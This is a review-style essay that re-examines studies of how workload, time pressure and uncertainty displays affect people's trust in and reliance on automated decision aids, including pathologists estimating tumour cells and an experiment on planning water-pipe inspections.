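The gain in accuracy is about what one would expect if the message simply made people switch. Participants who inspected the road manually during the storm were right about 86% of the time. With 63% manual inspections, expected accuracy is:

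0.63 × 86% + 0.37 × 50% ≈ 73%

This is close to the observed 72%. Even with the best warning, participants let the system do more than a third of the inspections, although it was right only half the time.

It is less clear that the message changed people's trust, which the researchers did not measure with ratings. People may have treated the message as an instruction. If it had only taught them to avoid the automation, we would expect them to have kept avoiding the automation after the weather improved. *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested this with 70 people, using only the written message and changing the weather twice. The software now also gave the warning when people trusted the automation too little.

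Among people who started in good weather, those with warnings inspected 19% of checkpoints manually at first, 50% during the storm and 22% after it. Those without warnings hardly changed, at 23%, 28% and 26%. The warnings therefore did not leave people reluctant to use the automation after the storm, although they could simply have been following the message each time.

The results were weaker for people who started in a storm, then had good weather and then another storm. With warnings, their manual inspections fell from 45% to 22% and then rose to 71%. Without warnings, they fell from 46% to 32% and then rose to 63%. These groups had only 14 and 21 people, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

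A similar method failed in the mission-planning task. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. They did not use the aid more accurately as a result, with either low or high transparency. One likely reason for the difference is that the drone operators only needed to choose an alternative that was much better than the automation. A message to check more carefully does not help participants identify the right vehicle, and people in the confidence experiment had spent longer on a mission without judging the advice any better.

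### What the software must know in advance

To give a useful warning, the software must determine whether the person or the automation is more likely to succeed under current conditions. It does not need exact success rates if the difference is large. In the pothole experiments, the researchers set the automation's success rate themselves and could assume that people would do better than the automation in a storm. For the second experiment, they checked this beforehand with 32 other people, who were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in a storm, compared with 88% and 50% for the automation.

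The comparison was clear in the storm, but in good weather the automation was only five points better than the average person. Some participants were probably better than the automation, so a warning that they were relying on it too little would have been wrong.

Measuring each operator separately would take many practice cases. Someone who is right 75% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% on 20 cases. Pilots encounter tailplane ice so rarely that nearly all the cases would have to come from a simulator, where they may perform differently.

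Okamura and Yamada suggest calculating the automation's success rate from models of its sensors and algorithms. A well-calibrated confidence score would provide this rate for each prediction, but an overconfident score could make the warnings harmful. Suppose a drone's score is 85% when it is really right 60% of the time, and the operator is right 75% of the time. The operator will get no warning when relying on the drone, but will be warned about trusting it too little when inspecting the road manually, even though manual inspection is more accurate.

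Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes similar difficulties in a project to help fighter pilots supervise software that flies the aircraft in a simulated dogfight. A head-mounted display included an estimate of the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, which was hard to calculate and useful only if reliable. The designers depended heavily on the software's developers for information, and different systems did not produce equivalent data. The software could also revise its assessments several times a second, so the display had to change more slowly for pilots to follow it. Some pilots asked to see an indicator of their tactical position only when they were on the defensive, which supports showing such information selectively.

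The test also leaves out the time and effort that the automation saves. To account for this, Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying the operator's success rate by a factor, γ. If γ is 0.8, an operator who is right 75% of the time gets an over-trust warning only when the automation's success rate is below 60%. They suggest using dual-task experiments to choose γ. In a real control room, the right value would change with the operator's cognitive load, so the software would also need to estimate how busy the operator was.

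Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, object that the test only counts past mistakes and ignores what the tasks were and what the person has learned from them. Their method instead predicts how likely the person is to use the aid on the next task, with and without seeing its confidence score. It shows the score if this would bring the predicted reliance closer to the aid's chance of success. For example, if the aid has a 30% chance of success and the person's predicted reliance is 70% without the score and 40% with it, showing the score reduces the gap from 40 points to 10.

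In a test with 52 people who read distorted text with an aid's help, this method let the researchers show fewer scores without making people's choices worse. Leaving out scores at random did make them worse. But the method first needed data from 151 other people who each did the same task 60 times, and it then predicted their choices correctly about 82% of the time.

The method's target is also questionable. If an aid is right 70% of the time and the person is right 95% of the time, the person should never use the aid, yet the method aims for 70% reliance. This matters less when the aid is almost certain to succeed or fail, as it usually was in this experiment. If the aid's chance of success were often near 60% or 70%, the software would need an estimate of how well the person could do alone.

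## Pathologists under time pressure and other loaded users

Okamura and Yamada's drone operators had an on-screen indicator of the aid's reliability, and some also got warnings. But many decision aids show only a prediction. Researchers have studied how pathologists, military aviators and students use such aids under load. Most found that people under load followed the aid more, but it is harder to tell whether this was a mistake.

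The load in these experiments came from less time, a second task or a harder main task. Under Holstein and colleagues' rule, which weighs accuracy against effort, each could lead a sensible person to rely more on the aid. A second task mainly increases the effort of working out one's own answer, a harder main task makes that answer less likely to be right, and a short deadline can do both. More reliance may not be sensible if the source of the load also makes the aid less accurate.

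### Estimating tumour cells

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested time pressure on 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. More than half of the 28 participants had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in 20 images of breast and bowel tissue.

Pathologists make this estimate before genetic tests on a tumour because the tests need a minimum share of tumour DNA. If they overestimate the share, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and get a false negative. The estimate is difficult because it depends on the number of cells, not the area they cover, and some types of cell are much larger than others. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work.

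Participants first judged all the images alone. Two weeks later, they judged them again with an AI system that showed its estimate, marked the cells it had detected and gave examples to explain its reasoning, but showed no confidence score. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real system trained on only one of the study's three image collections. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

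The table shows how far the estimates were from the true figure on average, in percentage points:

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| With the aid | 11.74 | 12.23 |

The aid significantly reduced errors, but the effect of time pressure is less certain. The countdown added 1.7 points to the average error without the aid and 0.5 points with it, but neither the overall effect of time pressure nor the difference between these two increases was significant. For the unaided estimates alone, Rosbach and colleagues report a significant decline in accuracy (p = 0.045), but they used a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would give p = 0.09.

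### More weight on the aid's estimate

Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − aid's| + |final − first|)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the aid predicts 60% and the final estimate is 50%, reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

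Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a model that predicted each final estimate from the pathologist's first estimate and the aid's. Under the countdown, the weight of the pathologist's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50, and the weight of the aid's rose from 0.41 to 0.48. They interpret this as anchoring, in which information pulls a person's later judgement towards it, and conclude that time pressure strengthens anchoring.

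But a rise in reliance is not necessarily a rise in over-reliance, because hurried people have more reason to take advice. Suppose the aid's typical error is the same as that of an unhurried pathologist, 13.55 points, and that the two make independent and unbiased errors. The best weight is then 0.50 without time pressure. With time pressure, it is:

15.29² ÷ (15.29² + 13.55²) ≈ 0.56

The ideal weight therefore rises by 0.06, the same as the rise in measured reliance. If the aid's typical error were 10 or 20 points instead, the ideal weight would still rise by about 0.05. So the pathologists may have adjusted to their own lower accuracy about as much as they should have. This comparison is rough because the drop in their accuracy is uncertain.

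### Reliance that might only be inconsistency

The pathologists gave their first and final estimates two weeks apart, and people often judge the same case differently after that long. The reliance formula counts any change as reliance, even a change away from the advice. If the pathologist in the example had lowered the estimate from 40% to 30%, reliance would have been 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25.

Even a pathologist who ignores the aid and simply estimates again would show reliance above zero. If both estimates and the aid's prediction are equally scattered around the true percentage, the second estimate will on average be as far from the first as from the prediction, and reliance will average 0.5. Real pathologists have habits that make their two estimates more alike, so their figure would be lower. Time pressure could raise it by making estimates more erratic.

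The fitted weights have the same problem. The first estimate and the aid's prediction both tend to be higher when the image contains more tumour cells, so both would help predict the second estimate even if the pathologist had not looked at the aid. The aid probably had some influence, since the estimates became more accurate, but a group that judged the images twice without the aid would have shown how much of the measured reliance was due to that influence.

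This also affects the finding that the pathologists gave more weight to good advice than to bad. The aid's prediction had a fitted weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the lower weight as a sign that people could not completely disregard inaccurate advice. However, someone whose first estimate was far off will usually do better on a second attempt, and so will move towards an accurate prediction even without using it.

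### Errors that came from the aid

Rosbach and colleagues checked whether estimates fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for one type of DNA sequencing. They counted a case as automation bias when a pathologist's first estimate was right, the aid was wrong and the final estimate was wrong too. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%.

The 7% figure understates how often pathologists gave in to wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those where the aid was right or the pathologist was wrong from the start. For example, if the aid had contradicted a correct first estimate 100 times, 38 errors would be a rate of 38%. In another 29 assessments, pathologists changed a wrong estimate to a right one after correct advice from the aid. So when pathologists crossed the 25% line to agree with the aid, the change was more often harmful than helpful,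 even though the aid reduced the average error.

Pathologists made 19 harmful changes both with and without the countdown, so by this measure time pressure did not increase over-reliance, although reliance rose. Rosbach and colleagues argue that the errors became more severe, because the final estimates in these cases were off by 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition and a lot of variation, this difference could easily be due to chance. It is about 1.35 standard errors, and significance usually requires about two.

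### Experience and self-confidence

Participants reported their experience in four bands, from less than five years to more than 15. Measured reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band. Pathologists also rated their confidence in their unaided estimate on a five-point scale, and reliance fell by 0.03 with each extra point, although this result was borderline significant (p = 0.050). Experienced and confident pathologists may have trusted their own judgement more, or they may have been more consistent, which would lower measured reliance whatever they thought of the aid.

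By contrast, reliance was 0.08 higher for each extra point of confidence in the final estimate. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by an aid may follow it more closely. But participants rated their confidence after making the estimate, so they may have felt confident because they and the aid agreed. Average confidence rose from 3.30 without the aid to 3.64 with it.

A pathologist who is sure of their first answer and relies less on the aid may also miss good advice. Rosbach and colleagues raise this concern about experience. They found that experience reduced reliance on the aid, but did not establish that it helped people recognise the aid's errors.

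### Following advice while trusting it less

Rosbach and colleagues did not ask participants how much they trusted the aid, but *Unveiling users' algorithm trust* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured both behaviour and trust ratings. In it, 51 college students estimated weights with an algorithm's advice under different levels of time pressure and cognitive load. Under time pressure, students used the advice more but afterwards gave the algorithm significantly lower trust ratings. Cognitive load had no significant effect on how much they used the advice. A further experiment with 54 people supported the importance of time pressure.

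The opposite changes in behaviour and ratings would make sense if students followed the advice because they had no time for anything better. They might then have felt less sure of the result, or resented depending on an algorithm they couldn't check.

The result for cognitive load is less informative because an experiment with 51 people could miss a moderate effect. It doesn't show that load makes no difference, but it does suggest that findings about deadlines may not apply to other kinds of load.

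Time pressure can also make people rely less on automation, as Rieger and Manzey found in a 2022 study cited by Rosbach and colleagues. If the advice takes time to read and understand, people in a hurry may do better to ignore it.

### Remembering digits

In De Marco, Indraccolo and colleagues' *Trust in AI Under Pressure* (2025), people who had to remember digits while answering questions chose an AI system's answers more often than people who did not. Participants answered 36 multiple-choice questions about entertainment, practical matters such as law and medicine, and moral dilemmas. For each question, they chose between an answer attributed to an expert AI system and one attributed to a human expert. Those in the high-load condition memorised eight digits before each question and recalled them afterwards.

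De Marco and colleagues assigned the AI labels at random, so the answers labelled as AI were no better or worse on average than the others. The result therefore does not show whether people became worse at judging advice. Participants also had to choose one of two advisers and could not give their own answer, so load may have made them prefer AI to human experts without making them more willing to take advice in general.

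### Aviators with four tasks at once

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, examined a heavier workload than remembering digits. Seventeen Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours, had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time in four trials of about five minutes each.

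Automation was available for all four tasks. Aviators could switch it on themselves, and if their performance on a task fell too low, a prompt suggested doing so. They rated their workload several times during each trial. The average rating was 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not, a significant difference.

Whether aviators switched on automation without a prompt depended more on the task. They did so for resource management in 59 of the 68 trials and for tracking in 51, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. Resource management and tracking need continuous attention, so automating them probably frees more attention for other tasks. Aviators also tended to leave the automation on longer when they had switched it on unprompted.

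Ranes and colleagues gave the aviators a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation before the trials, and the trust scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury after each one. People who were generally more trusting gave the automation higher ratings, but neither measure was significantly related to whether they accepted prompts, switched the automation on themselves or left it on. The researchers describe this as a gap between belief and behaviour.

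With 17 people, however, the correlation between trust ratings and average use of automation would have to be about 0.48 to reach significance, so only a strong relationship would have been detectable. Each aviator also gave one trust rating for the whole trial but made separate decisions about four tasks. An aviator might trust the automation to track a target but not to handle the radio, and a single rating would not show this difference.

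Ranes and colleagues varied the order of easy and hard periods rather than assigning people to high or low workload, so their finding about workload also needs caution. The order had no significant effect on the use of automation, but this was a weak test of load because both orders included easy and hard periods. The link between workload and accepted prompts relies on the aviators' own ratings, and something else, such as struggling with a particular task, could have led them both to report a higher workload and to accept help.

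Using the automation did not lower how much workload aviators felt. Ranes and colleagues suggest that they kept checking on it, so they had less to do but just as much to watch. It is also possible that aviators turned to the automation when they were busiest and it gave them some relief, so their ratings while using it were similar to their ratings at quieter times without it.

Task scores were about one point higher for each additional 10% of the time that the automation was on. The aviators therefore don't seem to have harmed their results by handing over more work, although they used the automation about equally whether its reliability was 70% or 90%. They had little time to notice the difference, and even the less reliable version may have been worth using when they had three other tasks to do.

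### More aircraft and a suspect aid

The idea that busy people will use automation they distrust is at least two decades old. Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) reported that people relied more on automation when their workload was higher. Daly had tested the idea in a 2002 master's thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, which Biros supervised. The 40 participants, mostly young Air Force officers and cadets, directed simulated aircraft against an enemy force. They could accept a computer's recommendations or direct each aircraft by hand, which took at least three mouse clicks.

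Daly told half of the participants that the system had been down after an enemy attack on it and that its recommendations might be unreliable. Half of each group then had about two and a half times as many aircraft to manage. There were ten people in each condition:

| What participants knew | Load | Trust afterwards (1–6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem reported | Low | 4.72 | 82% |
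| No problem reported | High | 4.90 | 84% |
| Aid possibly unreliable | Low | 3.54 | 42% |
| Aid possibly unreliable | High | 3.38 | 62% |

The warning reduced both trust in the aid and use of it. A higher load then restored about half of the lost use but none of the lost trust. Participants seem to have accepted more recommendations because they could not direct all the aircraft themselves.

Daly concludes that load changes the relationship between trust and use, but the evidence is a little weaker than it looks in the table. Under load, use rose by a significant 20 points among people who doubted the aid and by a non-significant 2 points among those who trusted it. To show that load affected the two groups differently, the 18-point difference between these rises must also be significant, and it falls just short (p ≈ 0.055, calculated from the published averages). People who trusted the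 aid were also already accepting more than four-fifths of its recommendations, so their use had less room to rise.

Daly cautions that overusing unreliable automation could have grave results in a war. In this experiment, though, Daly could not corrupt the recommendations, so the aid was as good for people who had been warned about it as for everyone else. When load made the warned group use the aid more, their behaviour moved closer to that of people who had not been warned, which may have been an improvement. The same change would have been dangerous if an enemy had tampered with the system.

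### Images that are hard to recognise

Daly's participants had more of the same work to do, whereas Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) made each decision harder. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, participants saw 240 pictures of objects such as boats and birds, obscured by varying amounts of visual noise. They had six seconds to choose one of four answers, then saw an AI system's answer and had another six seconds to decide. For half of the pictures, a heat map also showed which areas had influenced the system. The researchers analysed the results of 34 people.

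The system was right on 80% of the pictures at every level of difficulty, while people's own accuracy fell on the hard ones. Noise would normally make an AI system less accurate too.

Zhang and colleagues measured workload with electrodes on the scalp. As mental effort rises, a slow rhythm called theta tends to strengthen at the front of the head, while another called alpha weakens further back. The researchers used the ratio of the two to classify each first decision as high or low workload. For the easiest and hardest pictures, this classification matched their preassigned difficulty 79% of the time.

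When workload was high, people's odds of rejecting wrong advice were about a tenth of those at low workload. For example, if they rejected 90% of wrong advice at low workload, they would reject about 48% at high workload. But they did not accept significantly more of the correct advice when workload was high. The heat maps made no significant difference at either workload level.

Zhang and colleagues' measure probably exaggerates the change. With four possible answers, the person and the aid can give different wrong answers. The researchers adapted RSR to count switching to the aid's wrong answer in these cases as over-reliance, but they gave no credit to people who kept their own wrong answer.

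Suppose someone answers eight hard pictures correctly and eight incorrectly, then sees wrong advice on all sixteen that always differs from their own answer. If they keep six of their correct answers, their ordinary RSR is 75%. If they also switch to the aid's answer on four of the pictures they first got wrong, the adapted measure is 6 ÷ (6 + 2 + 4) = 50%. On easy pictures people seldom start with a wrong answer, so the two measures would be almost the same. The adapted score can therefore fall as pictures get harder, even if people keep their correct answers equally often.

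Final accuracy shows that people used the aid less effectively on hard decisions. At low workload, people with the aid were more accurate than either people or the aid alone. At high workload, they were less accurate than the aid, so they would have done better by following it every time. They accepted too much wrong advice and rejected too much correct advice. In signal detection terms, they seem to have become worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice, rather than simply more willing to accept it.

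Mental workload may not have caused this. Someone who can't make out the object in a picture has little evidence against a wrong answer, however much attention they have to spare. The brain signals confirm that hard pictures took more effort, but they don't show whether the effort or the lack of evidence was responsible. To separate the two, researchers have to load people's memory while keeping the main decision the same, as in the water-pipe experiments.

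### Which predictions fit

The three kinds of load had broadly similar effects on behaviour, but trust ratings did not follow the same pattern:

| Study | Source of load | Reliance under load | Trust ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Less time | Higher | Not measured |
| Yang and colleagues | Less time | Higher | Lower |
| De Marco and colleagues | Second task | More AI answers chosen | Not measured separately |
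| Ranes and colleagues | Several tasks | More prompts accepted | Did not predict use |
| Daly | More of the main task | Higher if people doubted the aid | Little change |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harder main task | More wrong advice accepted | Not measured |

Most of these results support the prediction that load makes people rely more on the aid. Daly's results fit it most clearly, because use of the aid rose while trust ratings hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues' results fit less well, because relying more on the aid should also have made people accept more correct advice.

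Only the ratings from Yang and colleagues support the prediction that load makes people distrust a system. That prediction also implies that people under load will reject more advice, but participants in the same study rejected less. None of the six studies varied an uncertainty display, so they can't show whether load stops people from using one.

### Trust from one decision to the next

Most of these studies compare average reliance at different levels of load, but load could also affect how people learn from each success or failure. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (*Human Factors*, August 2026) presents evidence that load interferes with some of the ways people update their trust but leaves others intact.

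Li and Steyvers's learning model, which separates baseline trust from sensitivity to the aid's confidence score, shows why this distinction could matter. If load removed only the sensitivity, a typical newcomer would expect the aid to be right about 65% of the time, whether it showed 50% or 90% confidence. The newcomer's average trust might look reasonable even though the score had no influence. If load affected only the baseline, the newcomer could still tell strong predictions from weak ones but might trust all of them too much or too little.

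A larger trial could help establish when load leads to over-reliance. *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026) describes a plan to recruit about 600 people, half in China and half in the United States. Each person completes eight reasoning tasks with AI recommendations, covering every combination of easy or difficult tasks and correct or incorrect recommendations. Cao registered the trial in August 2026 and planned to finish the experiment in November, but has not yet published results.

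The main outcome is whether people's answers are right. If difficulty lowers accuracy much more when the advice is wrong than when it is right, this would suggest people depend more on the aid when a task is hard. But every task comes with a recommendation, so the study doesn't directly measure how well people would do alone. Some people who fail a difficult task after wrong advice will have followed it, while others would have failed anyway.

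## Water-pipe predictions under memory load

Zhou and colleagues varied the uncertainty display and cognitive load together, unlike the experiments on busy pathologists, aviators and students. They asked 42 people to plan inspections of a water network with help from an automated assistant, while remembering between three and nine digits. They conclude that showing uncertainty raises trust when cognitive load is low and lowers it when load is high, but their published tests support only part of this conclusion.

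### Reading a performance curve

Water companies cannot inspect every pipe, so they use models based on past failures to decide which ones to inspect. A model's performance curve plots the share of failures the company would catch against how much of the network's length it inspects. A higher curve means the company would catch more failures by inspecting the same length of pipe.

In one example, a company that inspects 20% of the network would catch between 46% and 60% of failures with a blue model, and between 15% and 25% with a red one. Picking pipes at random should catch about 20%, so the red model is hardly better than guessing. These ranges show each model's uncertainty, and across all lengths they form a band around its curve. The red band is narrower than the blue one at this point, so the red model's predictions are less uncertain, though much less useful.

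Participants saw two models at a time, in one of three displays:

- Lines only, with no uncertainty shown.
- Separate bands, which do not touch. One model is better wherever in the bands the true values lie.
- Overlapping bands, with the narrower band inside the wider one. The less certain model could turn out to be better or worse than the other.

### The budget task

In each task, participants first studied the curves and answered comprehension questions about them. They then saw a recommendation from the assistant, which the researchers introduced as a new module still being tested. The assistant used the information from the two models to suggest a typical decision of average accuracy. Participants could accept the suggestion, change it or ignore it. For their own decision, they chose a model and estimated the length of pipe to inspect, aiming to keep the length short and the estimate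 precise.

After each decision, participants rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 9. They also had to recite the three, five, seven or nine digits they had been remembering. Each combination of display and load came up three times in random order, which made 36 decisions per person. Participants earned ten Australian dollars, five dollars or a chocolate bar, depending on how well they did.

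Fourteen participants were machine learning researchers, 19 were researchers in other fields and nine were administrative staff. Chen, who led the project, says that most of the researchers in other fields were software engineers or worked on subjects such as cloud computing, and that the administrative staff included receptionists, accountants and lawyers. They may therefore have had little experience of planning pipe inspections.

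### Three significant differences

Zhou and colleagues report three significant differences between pairs of conditions:

| Comparison | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Nine digits and three digits, with overlapping bands | Trust lower with nine digits | < 0.001 |
| Overlapping and separate bands, with three digits | Trust higher with overlapping bands | < 0.006 |
| Separate bands and lines only, with nine digits | Trust lower with separate bands | < 0.003 |

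The third result supports the claim that showing uncertainty lowers trust under high load, at least for separate bands. If showing uncertainty also raised trust under low load, trust under the three-digit load would be higher with bands than with lines only. Zhou and colleagues describe a trend in this direction but report no significant difference. Their significant result at low load compares two ways of showing uncertainty with each other.

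When the uncertainty bands overlapped, people trusted the assistant less as they had more digits to remember. Trust did not change significantly with memory load when the bands were separate or the display showed only lines.

### Whether the display's effect depends on load

If the effect of a display depends on load, the two factors interact. For bands and lines, the interaction is:

interaction = (trust with bands − trust with lines, at nine digits) − (trust with bands − trust with lines, at three digits)

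Suppose average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.50 with lines at both loads, but with bands is 0.55 at three digits and 0.42 at nine. The interaction is (0.42 − 0.50) − (0.55 − 0.50) = −0.13. The data support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion only if the interaction is reliably below zero. As with Daly's warned and unwarned officers, a significant difference at one load and a non-significant one at the other are not enough.

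The 2017 paper does not include a test of the interaction between uncertainty and load. *Effects of Personality Traits on User Trust in Human-Machine Collaborations*, a later analysis of the experiment by Zhou, Luo and Chen, reports no significant interaction but repeats the conclusion that showing uncertainty raises trust only under low load.

This doesn't rule out an interaction. The test covered all three displays and all four loads, so it could miss a reversal that appears only between three and nine digits. A test planned for that comparison would be more sensitive. The interaction is plausible, but the experiment has not established it.

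The later analysis also weakens one of the original results. The overall test of whether trust differed between the three displays under the nine-digit memory load originally gave a chi-squared value of 10.36, which is clearly significant. In the later paper the value is 5.97, which gives a p-value of 0.0505, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Zhou, Luo and Chen do not explain the change.

The paper also seems to count participants incorrectly. The pairwise comparisons used a test that ranks the differences between two conditions by size and adds up the ranks in each direction. With one difference for each of the 42 people, all the ranks total 903, but one of the published values is 1,177.5. The most likely explanation is that each person's three rounds were entered separately, as if 126 people had taken part. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so this would make the evidence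 look stronger than it is. The 2017 paper reports similar p-values for the same comparisons, so it may have the same problem.

### What the trust ratings can show

Zhou and colleagues rescaled the ratings so that each person's lowest became 0 and highest became 1:

scaled trust = (rating − person's lowest rating) ÷ (person's highest rating − person's lowest rating)

This removes differences in how people use the scale, but it also hides how much their trust changed. Someone whose ratings were all 7 or 8 gets scores of 0 and 1, and so does someone whose ratings ranged from 1 to 9. The published results use only the scaled scores, so it is unclear whether the extra digits lowered trust in the assistant by half a point or by three points.

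The experiment also can't show whether people's trust was well calibrated, because the assistant's accuracy did not vary between conditions and there is no correct level of trust to compare the ratings with. Lower trust under load could be an improvement if people had trusted the assistant too much before. It could also be a mistake, since people struggling to remember nine digits probably make worse estimates and have more reason to accept help. The glass-inspection experiment from the same project did vary accuracy, but not the display or the load.

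Zhou and colleagues also don't report how often participants accepted the recommendation. They may have followed it more often while trusting it less, as Yang and colleagues' hurried students did.

### Risk, ambiguity and difficult choices

Zhou and colleagues call the separate bands "risk" (known probabilities) and the overlapping bands "ambiguity" (unknown probabilities). But both displays show an interval without showing how likely the values inside it are, so strictly speaking both show ambiguity.

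Whether two bands overlap depends on how the models compare. If the blue model would catch 46% to 60% of failures, its uncertainty is the same whether the red model's interval is 15% to 25% or 50% to 56%. The second red interval overlaps the blue one, which makes it harder to choose between the models.

This suggests another explanation for the higher trust in the assistant with overlapping bands at three digits. People can see for themselves which model is better when the bands are separate, so they may welcome a recommendation more when the bands overlap. However, this does not explain the fall in trust with nine digits, when a recommendation should have been even more welcome.

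### Reading a graph and acting on it

Zhou and colleagues suggest that trust fell because remembering nine digits left people too little working memory to make sense of overlapping bands, and people distrust what they don't understand.

An earlier experiment casts some doubt on this. Allen, Edwards and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Decision Making*, tested how well people could use five kinds of graph while remembering an eight-digit number. In eight scenarios with uncertain outcomes, people estimated averages and probabilities from the graphs and decided what to do. Remembering the number had no overall effect on how accurately people read the graphs, but it made their decisions worse.

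In the water-pipe task, reading the graph might mean seeing that a model catches between 46% and 60% of failures at a given length. To decide on a budget, people have to compare two bands at several lengths and remember the results. If Allen and colleagues' finding applies here, people with nine digits to remember may have understood the bands but been unable to use them to decide. Their trust might then have fallen because they couldn't judge whether the recommendation was sensible.

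The best design depends on which explanation is right. If people can't read overlapping bands under load, a simpler display should help. If they can read the bands but can't use them, a display that does some of the comparison might be better, for example by marking the lengths at which one model is clearly ahead.

Allen and colleagues' results do not rule out the first explanation. The researchers did not study trust, and they found that load affected the use of some graphs more than others. People had particular trouble with a basic probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value is. Two overlapping bands could be more demanding than any of the five graphs.

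Zhou and colleagues collected data that could help settle this, since participants answered questions about the curves in every task. If participants answered as accurately with nine digits as with three, poor understanding would probably not explain their lower trust. The researchers also collected ratings of mental effort and the budgets, but they do not report how any of these three measures changed with load.

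### Skin responses

Zhou and colleagues also recorded participants' galvanic skin response, the change in how well skin conducts electricity as sweat glands become more active. Chen reports that with overlapping bands, four features of this signal increased significantly as people had more digits to remember. There was no significant change with lines only or separate bands. Trust ratings also changed significantly with load only when the bands overlapped.

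Chen concludes that the skin response can be used as an index of trust, but a stronger response may mean either more trust or less. With overlapping bands, the response rose with load while trust fell. At three digits, however, one feature of the response was higher on average with overlapping bands than with separate ones, and so was trust. At nine digits, the same feature was lower with separate bands than with lines only, and trust was lower too. These differences between displays were only trends, but Chen treats them as further evidence of a link.

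A simpler explanation for the effect of load is that skin response reflects effort. Remembering nine digits while viewing two overlapping bands is probably the hardest combination in the experiment, so people would sweat more whatever they thought of the assistant.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of participants suggests. The published statistics imply 116 measurements, or 29 at each load. If each person contributed one measurement per load, data from 13 of the 42 people are missing. Two of the four p-values, 0.033 and 0.048, would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four features.

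### Jobs and personalities

Trust fell with overlapping bands in all three job groups, but only the 19 researchers from other fields showed significant differences between displays at the three- and nine-digit memory loads. The other groups were smaller, with 14 and nine people, so this does not show that machine learning experts respond differently. *End-User Development for Interactive Data Analytics*, a related pipe-failure study by Zhou, Arshad and colleagues, found significant differences between user groups when participants saw models with or without supplementary information, but it measured people's confidence in their decisions rather than their trust in an assistant.

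Zhou, Luo and Chen looked for differences between personality groups instead. Before the experiment, participants completed a ten-item questionnaire on agreeableness, neuroticism, extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. The researchers divided them into high and low groups on each trait and repeated the tests in each group.

With three digits to remember, people low in agreeableness and people low in neuroticism trusted the assistant significantly more with overlapping bands than with lines only (p = 0.006 for both). The 2017 paper did not establish this rise in trust for participants as a whole. With nine digits, people high in neuroticism trusted the assistant more with lines only than with either kind of band. People low in extraversion trusted it more with lines only than with overlapping bands.

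These results could suggest hypotheses, but they are weak evidence about personality. The researchers had about 50 overall tests to run across ten groups, two loads and three displays, before any pairwise comparisons. They report 17 significant results, more than the two or three that chance alone would produce. But each participant belonged to five of the ten groups, so many of the results probably repeat the pattern in the full sample. A result that is significant among people low in agreeableness but not among people high in it also doesn't show that the two groups differ.

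Only one of the ten groups, people low in agreeableness, showed a significant interaction between display and load (p = 0.039). One such result in ten tests could easily be due to chance.

Zhou, Luo and Chen nevertheless recommend assigning people to tasks by personality. They suggest recruiting people high in neuroticism and low in extraversion for decisions under high load without uncertainty displays, because such people trusted the assistant more in those conditions. But the analysis does not show that these people made better decisions.

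### A memory aid with a quality label

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the water-pipe experiment, and Han's snow-forecast experiment has no usable trust ratings. An older study, *Evaluating the Effects of Displaying Uncertainty in Context-Aware Applications* by Antifakos, Schwaninger and Schiele, combined an uncertainty display with different levels of difficulty and also varied the accuracy of a memory aid. The researchers briefly showed 24 students ten numbers between 1 and 20 and asked them to tick the ones they had seen. The imperfect aid marked some numbers in red as a tip.

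The students saw the ten numbers for 0.2, 0.8 or 3.2 seconds. The tips had three levels of quality, so a number marked in red was 60%, 75% or 90% likely to be one of the ten. In half of each student's 180 trials, a label showed whether the tip's quality was low, medium or high.

Half of the students gained one point for each right number and lost two for each wrong one. If p is the chance that a marked number is right, ticking it is worth:

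p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

Ticking a marked number raises the expected score only if p, the chance that the number is correct, is above two-thirds. The aid marked ten numbers on average, so a student who remembered nothing and ticked all of them would gain about 7 points with a high-quality tip and 2.5 with a medium-quality one, but lose 2 with a low-quality one. This student could therefore use the label to decide when to ignore the tip. A student who remembered all ten numbers would not need the label.

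The results broadly fit this reasoning. Students ticked more correct numbers with the label, especially when the tip was good and they had little time to see the numbers. Overall, they did not tick significantly more wrong ones. A second experiment, in which people packed wireless sensors into a box, replicated the main findings.

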